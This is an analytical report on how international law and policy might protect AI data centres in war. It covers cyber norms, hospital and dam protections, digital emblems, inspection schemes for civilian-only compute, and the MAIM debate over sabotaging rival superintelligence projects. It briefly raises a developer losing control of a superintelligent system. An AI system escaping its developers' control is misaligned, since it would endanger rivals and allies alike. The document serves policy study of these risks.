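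The number of attacks the norms have prevented is unknown, because states rarely announce a decision not to attack. But the 2025 final report, which every participating state accepted, expressed serious concern about an increase in malicious activity affecting critical infrastructure. The norms have so far given governments shared terms for making accusations, and there is little sign that they have restrained the states most willing to attack.

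A state could fully comply with norm (f) and still conduct espionage like the campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, if the intruders only copied data.

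## Giving AI facilities a protected status through emblems, lists and separate sites

The UN norms are meant for peacetime. In war, IHL already protects a few kinds of places more strongly than ordinary civilian objects. For example, an army must meet extra conditions, on top of the ordinary targeting rules, before it attacks a hospital or a nuclear power station. States could add AI facilities to this group.

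### Hospitals, dams, agreed zones and non-attack lists

| Protected place | Reason for protection | Conditions | How protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | The wounded and sick need care whichever side they are on | The unit does only medical work, and a civilian hospital has its state's recognition | Someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties, and ignores a warning |
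| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | An attack could release water or radioactivity | The release could cause severe losses among civilians | The site gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to end it; a dam or dyke must also be serving an abnormal function |
| Neutralised and demilitarised zones | People need a refuge from the fighting | The warring parties agree on the zone, and military activity there stops | The agreement expires, or one side seriously breaches it |
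| Nuclear installations in India and Pakistan | An attack could spread radioactive material | Each state gives the other a list of its sites every year | The agreement has no exception for military use |

IHL protects hospitals for the sake of their patients, so a building's commercial value is irrelevant. On the example campus, the 300 accelerators that analyse brain scans might qualify as part of a medical service if the company reserved them for that work and State B recognised it, but the other 99,700 would not. Even this strong protection often fails in practice. The World Health Organization counted more than 1,600 attacks on healthcare facilities in 2024, according to the Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war*.

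Article 56 of Additional Protocol I protects only dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, so it does not cover AI campuses. The reason for the rule does not apply to them either, because a burning data centre releases nothing that could kill people for miles around. For states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, attackers need only take "particular care" with the listed installations under the customary rule in the ICRC's study.

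The article could still affect a campus that has its own nuclear power station. It also restricts attacks on military objectives near the reactor if the attacks might release radioactivity. A data centre full of military servers could therefore be protected because it is beside a reactor. Under the Protocol, states must try to avoid placing military objectives near such installations. If the reactor supplied the 3,000 military accelerators, they would use about 4.5 of the campus's 150 megawatts. C would then struggle to justify bombing the reactor, because it could cut the cable to the second building instead.

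Agreed zones are more flexible. Under Article 60 of the Protocol, the parties can set up a demilitarised zone in peacetime or during a war. Normally, all combatants and mobile weapons must leave, and "any activity linked to the military effort" must stop. The last condition would exclude a campus that trained models for an arms manufacturer, even if no soldier used it. If one side seriously breaches the agreement, the other is released from it, but civilian objects in the zone keep their ordinary protection.

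India and Pakistan signed an agreement in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. They have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, including after they fought a limited war in 1999. Neither side inspects the other's sites, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. The agreement prohibits any action intended to destroy or damage a listed installation, so it could apply to malware as well as bombs. It would not prohibit espionage that only copies files.

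The agreement suits both governments because radioactive fallout from a neighbour's reactor could reach their own people. Destroying an AI campus would not expose the attacker's population to a similar danger. A similar list of AI sites would be most attractive to two states with comparable AI industries, since each would gain about as much protection as it gave. A state with no leading developer would give up military options for very little protection in return.

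### How the digital emblem would work

A remote hacker cannot see the red cross on a hospital's roof, so in 2020 the ICRC began work on a digital version. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* (2025) reports how two ICRC advisers, Samit D'Cunha and Mauro Vignati, explained it. The marking would be a cryptographic certificate, a small signed file that anyone can check but only the issuing authority can create. A hospital's system would make the certificate available to other computers, and a military hacker's software would check for it before going further.

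One proposal would distribute the emblem through the domain name system, the internet's address directory. The emblem would not block an intruder, so it would work only if the intruder were willing to obey the law. Vignati said programmers would also have to design malware that operates without human intervention to look for the emblem.

The digital emblem would have the same users as the physical one: military medical services, civilian hospitals and other medical units with official permission, and the organisations of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. It would show legal protection that a system already has rather than create it, so a hospital without an emblem would still be entitled to protection.

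An army might try to mark its own servers as medical, so certificates would be publicly visible to help outsiders notice any that covered the wrong machines. IHL also prohibits improper use of the emblem, on servers as well as on buildings. A hospital could remove the marking if it feared attracting criminals, though Vignati thought the added risk was limited because attackers can already identify hospitals by other means.

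The emblem was still at an early stage in 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, approved a working group on digital emblems in May 2025. According to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group was due to start its final review of the requirements by 30 November 2025. In July 2026 it had a 20-page draft of the requirements, and IETF listed no finished standard. *Digital Emblems* (Rosenberg, 2026), a separate draft, explores how the parts might fit together but doesn't propose a specific design.

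The legal work is also unfinished. States could amend the existing Protocols, conclude a new agreement or make unilateral declarations, and two warring parties could agree to respect the marking. Additional Protocol I already contains technical standards for identifying medical units by radio and other signals, so a digital standard would have a precedent.

A commercial AI developer would not qualify for the emblem, even if hospitals use its model, because its main work is neither medical nor humanitarian. If the company put the emblem on its training cluster, intruders would be less likely to trust the emblem on hospitals.

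The technology can also mark assets that the red cross does not cover. *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a digital emblem as a way for an asset to signal that it should receive protection or special treatment under some set of rules. Engineers could use the same certificates to mark civilian AI sites, but governments would first have to agree on what the marking meant. They would also have to decide whether it forbade copying a site's data, because a spy may lawfully enter an ordinary civilian network in war.

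### The 2024 resolution and the November 2026 guidance

States discussed protecting civilians from cyber operations at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in October 2024, and the conference adopted a resolution on the subject. Rodenhauser, in *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*, describes it as the first humanitarian resolution on information technology. The resolution affirms that IHL protects civilians against the risks of cyber operations and that parties must respect medical facilities and humanitarian work. It also encourages the ICRC to keep studying the purpose and feasibility of a digital emblem.

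The resolution is not a treaty, and it gives data centres no special status. It mentions technology companies as organisations with which the Red Cross and Red Crescent should discuss IHL. Soon afterwards, nearly 160 companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord pledged to support the digital emblem, which would mainly protect the companies' medical and humanitarian customers.

The resolution also led to the technology workstream of the Global IHL Initiative, the ICRC-backed effort to strengthen respect for IHL. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland chaired the workstream with the ICRC. The chairs published a first draft of its outcome document on 1 April 2026. In July, the ICRC still described the final text as forthcoming.

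Süddeutsche Zeitung's *160 Staaten wollen Einhaltung des Kriegsrechts verbessern* reports that the initiative's November guidance on new technologies proposes protective zones around important facilities, better checking of information about possible targets, and rules on soldiers' use of digital devices. Protective zones could help a data centre that runs hospitals or water systems, although neither that report nor Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses* mentions a recommendation on data centres.

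The workstream's discussions of data centres show more clearly what its members were considering. Zhou wrote in April that not every military use makes civilian computing infrastructure a military objective. Zhou also wrote that states should clarify in peacetime when it does, and keep military and civilian systems apart. This would apply the existing rules more carefully without giving an AI campus more legal protection than any other civilian building.

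New special protection would also conflict with the initiative's approach. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told governments in Geneva in November, "We don't need stricter rules", and asked them to respect the ones they have. By then 127 states had joined the initiative, up from 118 in mid-August. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement similarly called for respect for its emblems at a meeting on 3 and 4 December. Libnanews' *La Croix-Rouge appelle à protéger les secours avant la conférence de Jordanie* notes that the Movement's resolution creates no new treaty.

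This approach is reasonable for hospitals, which already have strong legal protection but mainly suffer because armies violate it. It is less convincing for data centres, because governments still disagree about what the existing rules forbid. Clarifying that deleting civilian data counts as an attack might help AI developers more than an emblem would.

### The proposal to put data centres off limits

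The digital rights organisation SMEX favours much broader protection. *Dual-use and dual damage* (Kayyali, 2026) sets out SMEX's position that data centres should not be lawful targets under IHL, because so many essential services depend on them. The organisation's executive director, Mohamad Najem, compares data centres to the electric grid and sewage systems.

SMEX qualifies this position. It asks governments and companies to take precautions so that data centres "do not become lawful targets", and so accepts that military use could make them lawful targets. It also says that destroying data centres probably causes far more civilian damage than military advantage at present, but that this may change. The position is therefore better read as a call for new policy than as a description of the law.

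SMEX's claim, if read as a description of the law, conflicts with the ordinary test for a military objective. UNIDIR and Buzatu both accept that a commercial data centre can meet that test. The comparison with the electric grid does not support SMEX's claim, since power stations can become targets too.

Complete immunity would encourage armies to move their targeting systems into commercial data centres. Their enemies would then probably break the rule rather than tolerate those systems. SMEX's demand for strict separation between military and civilian computing would reduce this problem, but if immunity depends on separation, someone has to check that the separation exists.

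### A civilian-only version of the example campus

Suppose State B wants the strongest protection it can get for the example campus. It moves its army's 3,000 accelerators to another site, which leaves 97,000 on the campus. In peacetime, B and C then sign an agreement with five main terms:

- B declares the location of the campus, its buildings and the number of accelerators, and promises that no armed force, intelligence agency or arms manufacturer will use them.
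- B gives up any power to take over the machines in a war.
- C promises not to attack or disable the campus, corrupt or delete its data, or copy its weights.
- Inspectors from states outside the dispute check B's promise in peace and war.
- If the inspectors find military work, C must give B 72 hours to stop it. If B does not, the special status ends and the ordinary rules of IHL apply.

The closest existing model is a 1999 treaty that gives "enhanced protection" to cultural sites of the greatest importance for humanity. The state that controls such a site must declare that it will not use the site for military purposes. If it breaks that promise and the site becomes a military objective, an enemy may attack only if that is the only feasible way to end the military use. The enemy must normally also warn the state and give it reasonable time to comply.

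An AI campus with no military role is already a civilian object, so B would gain nothing from a promise not to bomb it. The agreement is useful because it also prohibits C from copying the weights, and from deleting them even if C does not regard data as an object. The inspections would make it harder for C to claim that it suspected military use, and the 72-hour period would give B a chance to correct a violation before C attacked.

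State A, where the company is incorporated, would also need to join, because otherwise its army could use the machines through the company or take a copy of the finished model. B would also have to change any law that let its government seize computing capacity in an emergency. Russia could not credibly make such a promise while its November 2026 order on private data centres remains in force.

### Checking for military work without seeing the weights

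*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could check one another's AI work. Its examples concern limits on large training runs, not bans on military use, but some of the methods would also help at the campus.

Inspectors would first count the accelerators and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately if they allowed access. The company would then keep a record of every job, including which machines ran it and for how long. With 97,000 accelerators, the record would have to account for 2,328,000 accelerator-hours a day, and the company would have to explain any missing hours.

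Inspectors could check the company's record by choosing some jobs at random and having them run again. The company would give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short number calculated from the file that stores them. Any change to the file would change the number, but nobody could reconstruct the weights from the number. The second run would take place in a data centre that both states trusted, and the inspectors would learn only whether the program, fingerprint and results matched the record.

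Suppose the army secretly returned to 3,000 of the 97,000 accelerators, and the company recorded false jobs for them. If a share *p* of the accelerator-hours is falsely recorded and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Here *p* is about 3.1%, so 100 checks would have a 96% chance of finding one. If the army used only 30 accelerators, 100 checks would have a 3% chance, and inspectors would need about 9,700 checks to reach 95%.

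A secure processor attached to each accelerator could make the checks more thorough. It would take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and report only whether they matched. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They caution that most of the methods they describe still need years of work, and that a data centre trusted by rival states would be hard to create.

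Even perfect records would not show what a computing job was for. The same calculations could count lorries in aerial photographs for a traffic authority or an artillery unit. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs inefficient but still let the chips answer text queries. This could separate training from everyday use of a model, but either can be civilian or military.

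Inspectors would therefore need to examine customers as well as computers. They could read contracts, trace payments, interview employees and protect whistleblowers, none of which requires access to the model's weights. These methods would probably expose a large army contract, but they would be less likely to detect an intelligence officer with an ordinary subscription or a private firm that passed the model's answers to the army. Reading every user's conversations might detect more of these cases, but it would violate the privacy of millions of civilians.

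C would also worry about models leaving the campus. The company could train a model there for entirely civilian reasons and later give the two-terabyte file to B's army, which could run it elsewhere, and inspectors might never know. Inspectors could try to keep every copy at inspected sites, but then the company could not release the weights publicly or let customers run the model on their own machines.

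B also has reason to distrust inspections, because an inspector who learns how the cooling and networks work could help C sabotage them. Inspectors from neutral states would reduce that risk but not remove it. C would face the greatest uncertainty after fighting began, when B's army would have the strongest reason to use the 97,000 accelerators and could order the inspectors to leave. C could treat their expulsion as a breach and end the special status, but it would still need evidence of military use to attack the campus lawfully.

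## The argument for keeping AI projects open to sabotage

Some strategists believe that putting AI facilities off limits would be dangerous. If one country were about to build an AI system that would let it dominate all the others, they argue, its rivals would need a way to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They called the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

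### How MAIM is supposed to work

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, and perhaps find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that rivals could not trust the state's promise to use the system peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger both its rivals and its allies.

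The next premise is that rivals can disable such a project. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most of these developers have weak security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. If each government knows that others can and will disable its project, it has a reason not to race for superiority.

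The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But under MAIM a state acts before its rival succeeds, instead of retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Sabotage would begin with mild measures to give the rival chances to back down. David Abecassis describes the escalation ladder in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The ladder starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

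To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss which projects they would find intolerable, explain how they would respond, and accept ways of checking one another's work. Governments would also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services and build large data centres far from towns, which would reduce civilian harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors also ask states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, a request that conflicts with the aims of AI developers.

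### Whether rivals could see a dangerous project in time

Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI project to watch, but they may reveal little about its progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model. R1 cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, partly because of better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

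A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that the rival was racing to superintelligence, or it might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Because missing a breakthrough could be fatal, a frightened government may act on weak evidence, and a rival that expects this has a reason to strike first. Arnold adds that spying can raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it too.

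Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also cite projections that AI systems doing research without human help would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Inspections could eventually supplement spying, and the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them.

The MIRI essay calls this last argument circular. A state needs to see a rival's project before it can credibly threaten sabotage, but under MAIM the state would use that threat to get access to the project. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, states in any race would have the same blind spots, but a government that has committed itself to sabotage has more ways to turn a mistaken report into a conflict.

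### Whether states can set red lines

AI develops in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask at which step China would decide that American progress had gone too far. A developer could keep advancing without ever doing anything that obviously justified an attack.

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Even this is hard to separate from normal work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, and that this may be an early stage of the full automation of AI research. According to the MIRI essay, a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers cannot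 reliably predict how much better it will be.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack must be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable".

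Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened decides for itself whether its rival has crossed the line. Both comparisons leave out this important difference. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and courts settle disputes over what "reasonable" means.

Abecassis suggests setting the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other governments could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a line would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI.

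### Whether sabotage would gain enough time

A developer that discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Damaging the hardware also has limits. The Stuxnet malware probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. These exercises are weak evidence because there were few of them and the results depend on their assumptions.

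A government can also offset its losses by reallocating the machines that survive. Suppose State B has ten campuses like the example campus, each owned by a different company, and State C destroys five of them, including the leading developer's. B still has 500,000 accelerators. If it gives nine-tenths of them to the leading developer, that company will have 450,000, more than six times the 70,000 it was using for training. B's public would lose most of its AI services, but the project C feared might have more computing power than before, if the company had kept a copy of its work elsewhere.

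In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could carry out a sufficiently large attack, because without nuclear weapons neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Mazarr and two colleagues have also argued that a government gains little by giving in, since halting its own project would harm it about as much as losing the project to sabotage.

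Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without permanently stopping a project. A developer that expects interference must spend money on defence, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refuses all negotiation and keeps going, its rivals at least learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably defend sabotage as a way to slow a project, but they give up much of the original claim that rivals can reliably disable one.

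### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If so, their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, has examined what the United States could do if China were first to develop AI that matches human reasoning. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but calls physical attacks the most dangerous option. The article also asks whether China could use the same reasoning to justify bombing American data centres.

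Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. However, they think leaders might take that risk if they could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The transparency that MAIM's supporters want would prevent some mistaken attacks, but it could also give a government the evidence that persuades it to attack.

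Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects become highly resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence will depend entirely on threats of missile strikes. Developers are already trying to protect their model weights from the most capable states, and many of those defences also keep saboteurs out. If they succeed, rival states will lose the mildest options for escalation.

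### What the strikes of 2026 add

Kutuzov, writing for Oninvest, points out that the MAIM paper considered physical attacks on data centres unlikely, and that Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf almost exactly a year later. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, treat those strikes as evidence that data centres become strategic targets once AI is a source of national power. They add that Iran later threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but had not done so when they wrote.

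The strikes support the premise that expensive data centres are vulnerable to cheap drones. They do not test MAIM, because Iran was already at war and did not claim to be stopping a race to superintelligence.

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex are closer to what MAIM describes, since they hit AI supercomputers in a nuclear-armed state. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so one more drone attack escalated the conflict far less than one between the United States and China would in peacetime. Sanctions also make Yandex's chips unusually hard to replace, so an attack on American or Chinese data centres would probably cause a shorter delay.

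The war is also some evidence against the idea that mutual vulnerability restrains everyone. Russia and Ukraine could each reach the other's data centres, and both attacked them. MAIM's supporters could answer that the two sides had not agreed on red lines, and that Ukraine had already moved some of its critical computing abroad.

### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr thinks MAIM has the logic of nuclear deterrence backwards. The Cold War balance lasted because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. Mazarr therefore proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while dispersing and hardening their own facilities. Both would keep spying on each other and investing enough to avoid falling far behind.

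This strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one country complete dominance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, but want measures that would avoid disaster however the technology develops. Neither proposal requires the United States to slow its own AI development.

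The two camps mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. If it improves gradually, a government that falls behind can catch up, and sabotage is a needless risk. If a lead of a few months could become permanent, a promise not to interfere would be very hard to keep. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that wary rivals would agree to limits on AI development without a way to detect and stop violations. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue more optimistically that mutual restraint on advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries.

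### Three possible bans on sabotage

Many governments would already regard most peacetime sabotage of an AI developer as a violation of sovereignty. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, and that sabotage would then be self-defence. Existing law gives this little support, because self-defence requires an armed attack and training a model is not one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments recognise the danger. A norm that protected every AI project would make that change harder, so whether a new norm could coexist with MAIM depends on what it covers.

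| Peacetime ban | What states could still sabotage | Who decides whether a site is protected | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Nobody, once the site is on a list | That it runs an AI facility |
| Conditional | Projects that meet agreed criteria for danger | A body that both sides accept | That its project does not meet the criteria |
| Limited | Facilities that do not serve civilians | The host state, subject to challenge | That civilians depend on the site |

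A full ban is the simplest option for a developer, because nobody has to judge what its project is for. Mazarr's proposed promise between the United States and China comes closest to such a ban. A ban would fit strategies based on resilience but contradict MAIM. Governments would be most tempted to break it in the emergency that MAIM's supporters fear. A victim would also have to identify the saboteur before it could enforce the ban, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can trace the attack.

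A full ban on sabotage could still allow spying, which would let C check whether B was close to a breakthrough. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay describes stealing weights as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between rivals without destroying anything. Stealing the weights might reassure C, but allowing it would leave the company's most valuable asset unprotected and give a second state a potentially dangerous model.

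A conditional ban is meant to reconcile protection with MAIM, but states would find it difficult to agree on who decides whether a project is dangerous. If C could declare B's project dangerous on its own, the ban would add little to MAIM. If the UN Security Council decided, the United States and China could each veto a finding against its own developers. An independent technical panel would be fairer, but both countries would have to give it access to their most secret projects. The treaty would also need a default for cases where the panel could not agree, and protecting the project by default would favour the developer, while allowing sabotage would favour its rivals.

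The criteria for what counts as dangerous matter just as much. Suppose the treaty covered any training run above 100 million accelerator-hours. The 70,000 training accelerators on the example campus use 1.68 million accelerator-hours a day, so a run using all of them would reach that threshold in about 60 days, even if it was training an ordinary public model. A ban on fully automated AI research would target the danger better, but inspectors would have to find out what the machines were doing as well as how long they ran.

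Proving that something is not happening is an old problem in arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal, partly because those were the hardest to detect from outside. A similar compromise on AI would favour limits on chips and data centres over limits on research methods.

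The company could make its declared work easier to check, although it could not prove that it had no secret project elsewhere. It could limit how many accelerators its AI agents may use for research, require a person to approve each major experiment, and let inspectors compare its records with the machines' activity. B's government would have to support these checks because the company could not join the treaty itself.

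If the panel found the project dangerous, it could give B 30 days to get the company to pause before the exemption took effect. This would protect the company from a sudden attack based on a mistake. But it would also give the company time to strengthen its defences and move copies of its work, so a fair procedure would make covert sabotage much less effective.

A limited ban would be the easiest to combine with the MAIM proposal, under which rivals would already spare data centres that only run consumer services. B would designate the sites or machines that civilians depend on, and C could ask neutral inspectors to review the list. The company could use contracts and service records to show that 27,000 accelerators on the example campus serve the public. It would also have to show that it does not use them for automated AI research at night, when fewer customers need them.

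Protecting those machines would restrict what C could do to the others. C could not cut the cooling for the whole campus to stop the training run, because the public service would stop too. A developer might exploit this by moving a hospital's software into the training building. The treaty could discourage that by protecting the hospital's service but not the building. C could then still corrupt or halt the training run if it could leave the hospital's machines working. The ban would therefore not protect the company's next model until its release, although a rival would most want to sabotage it before then.
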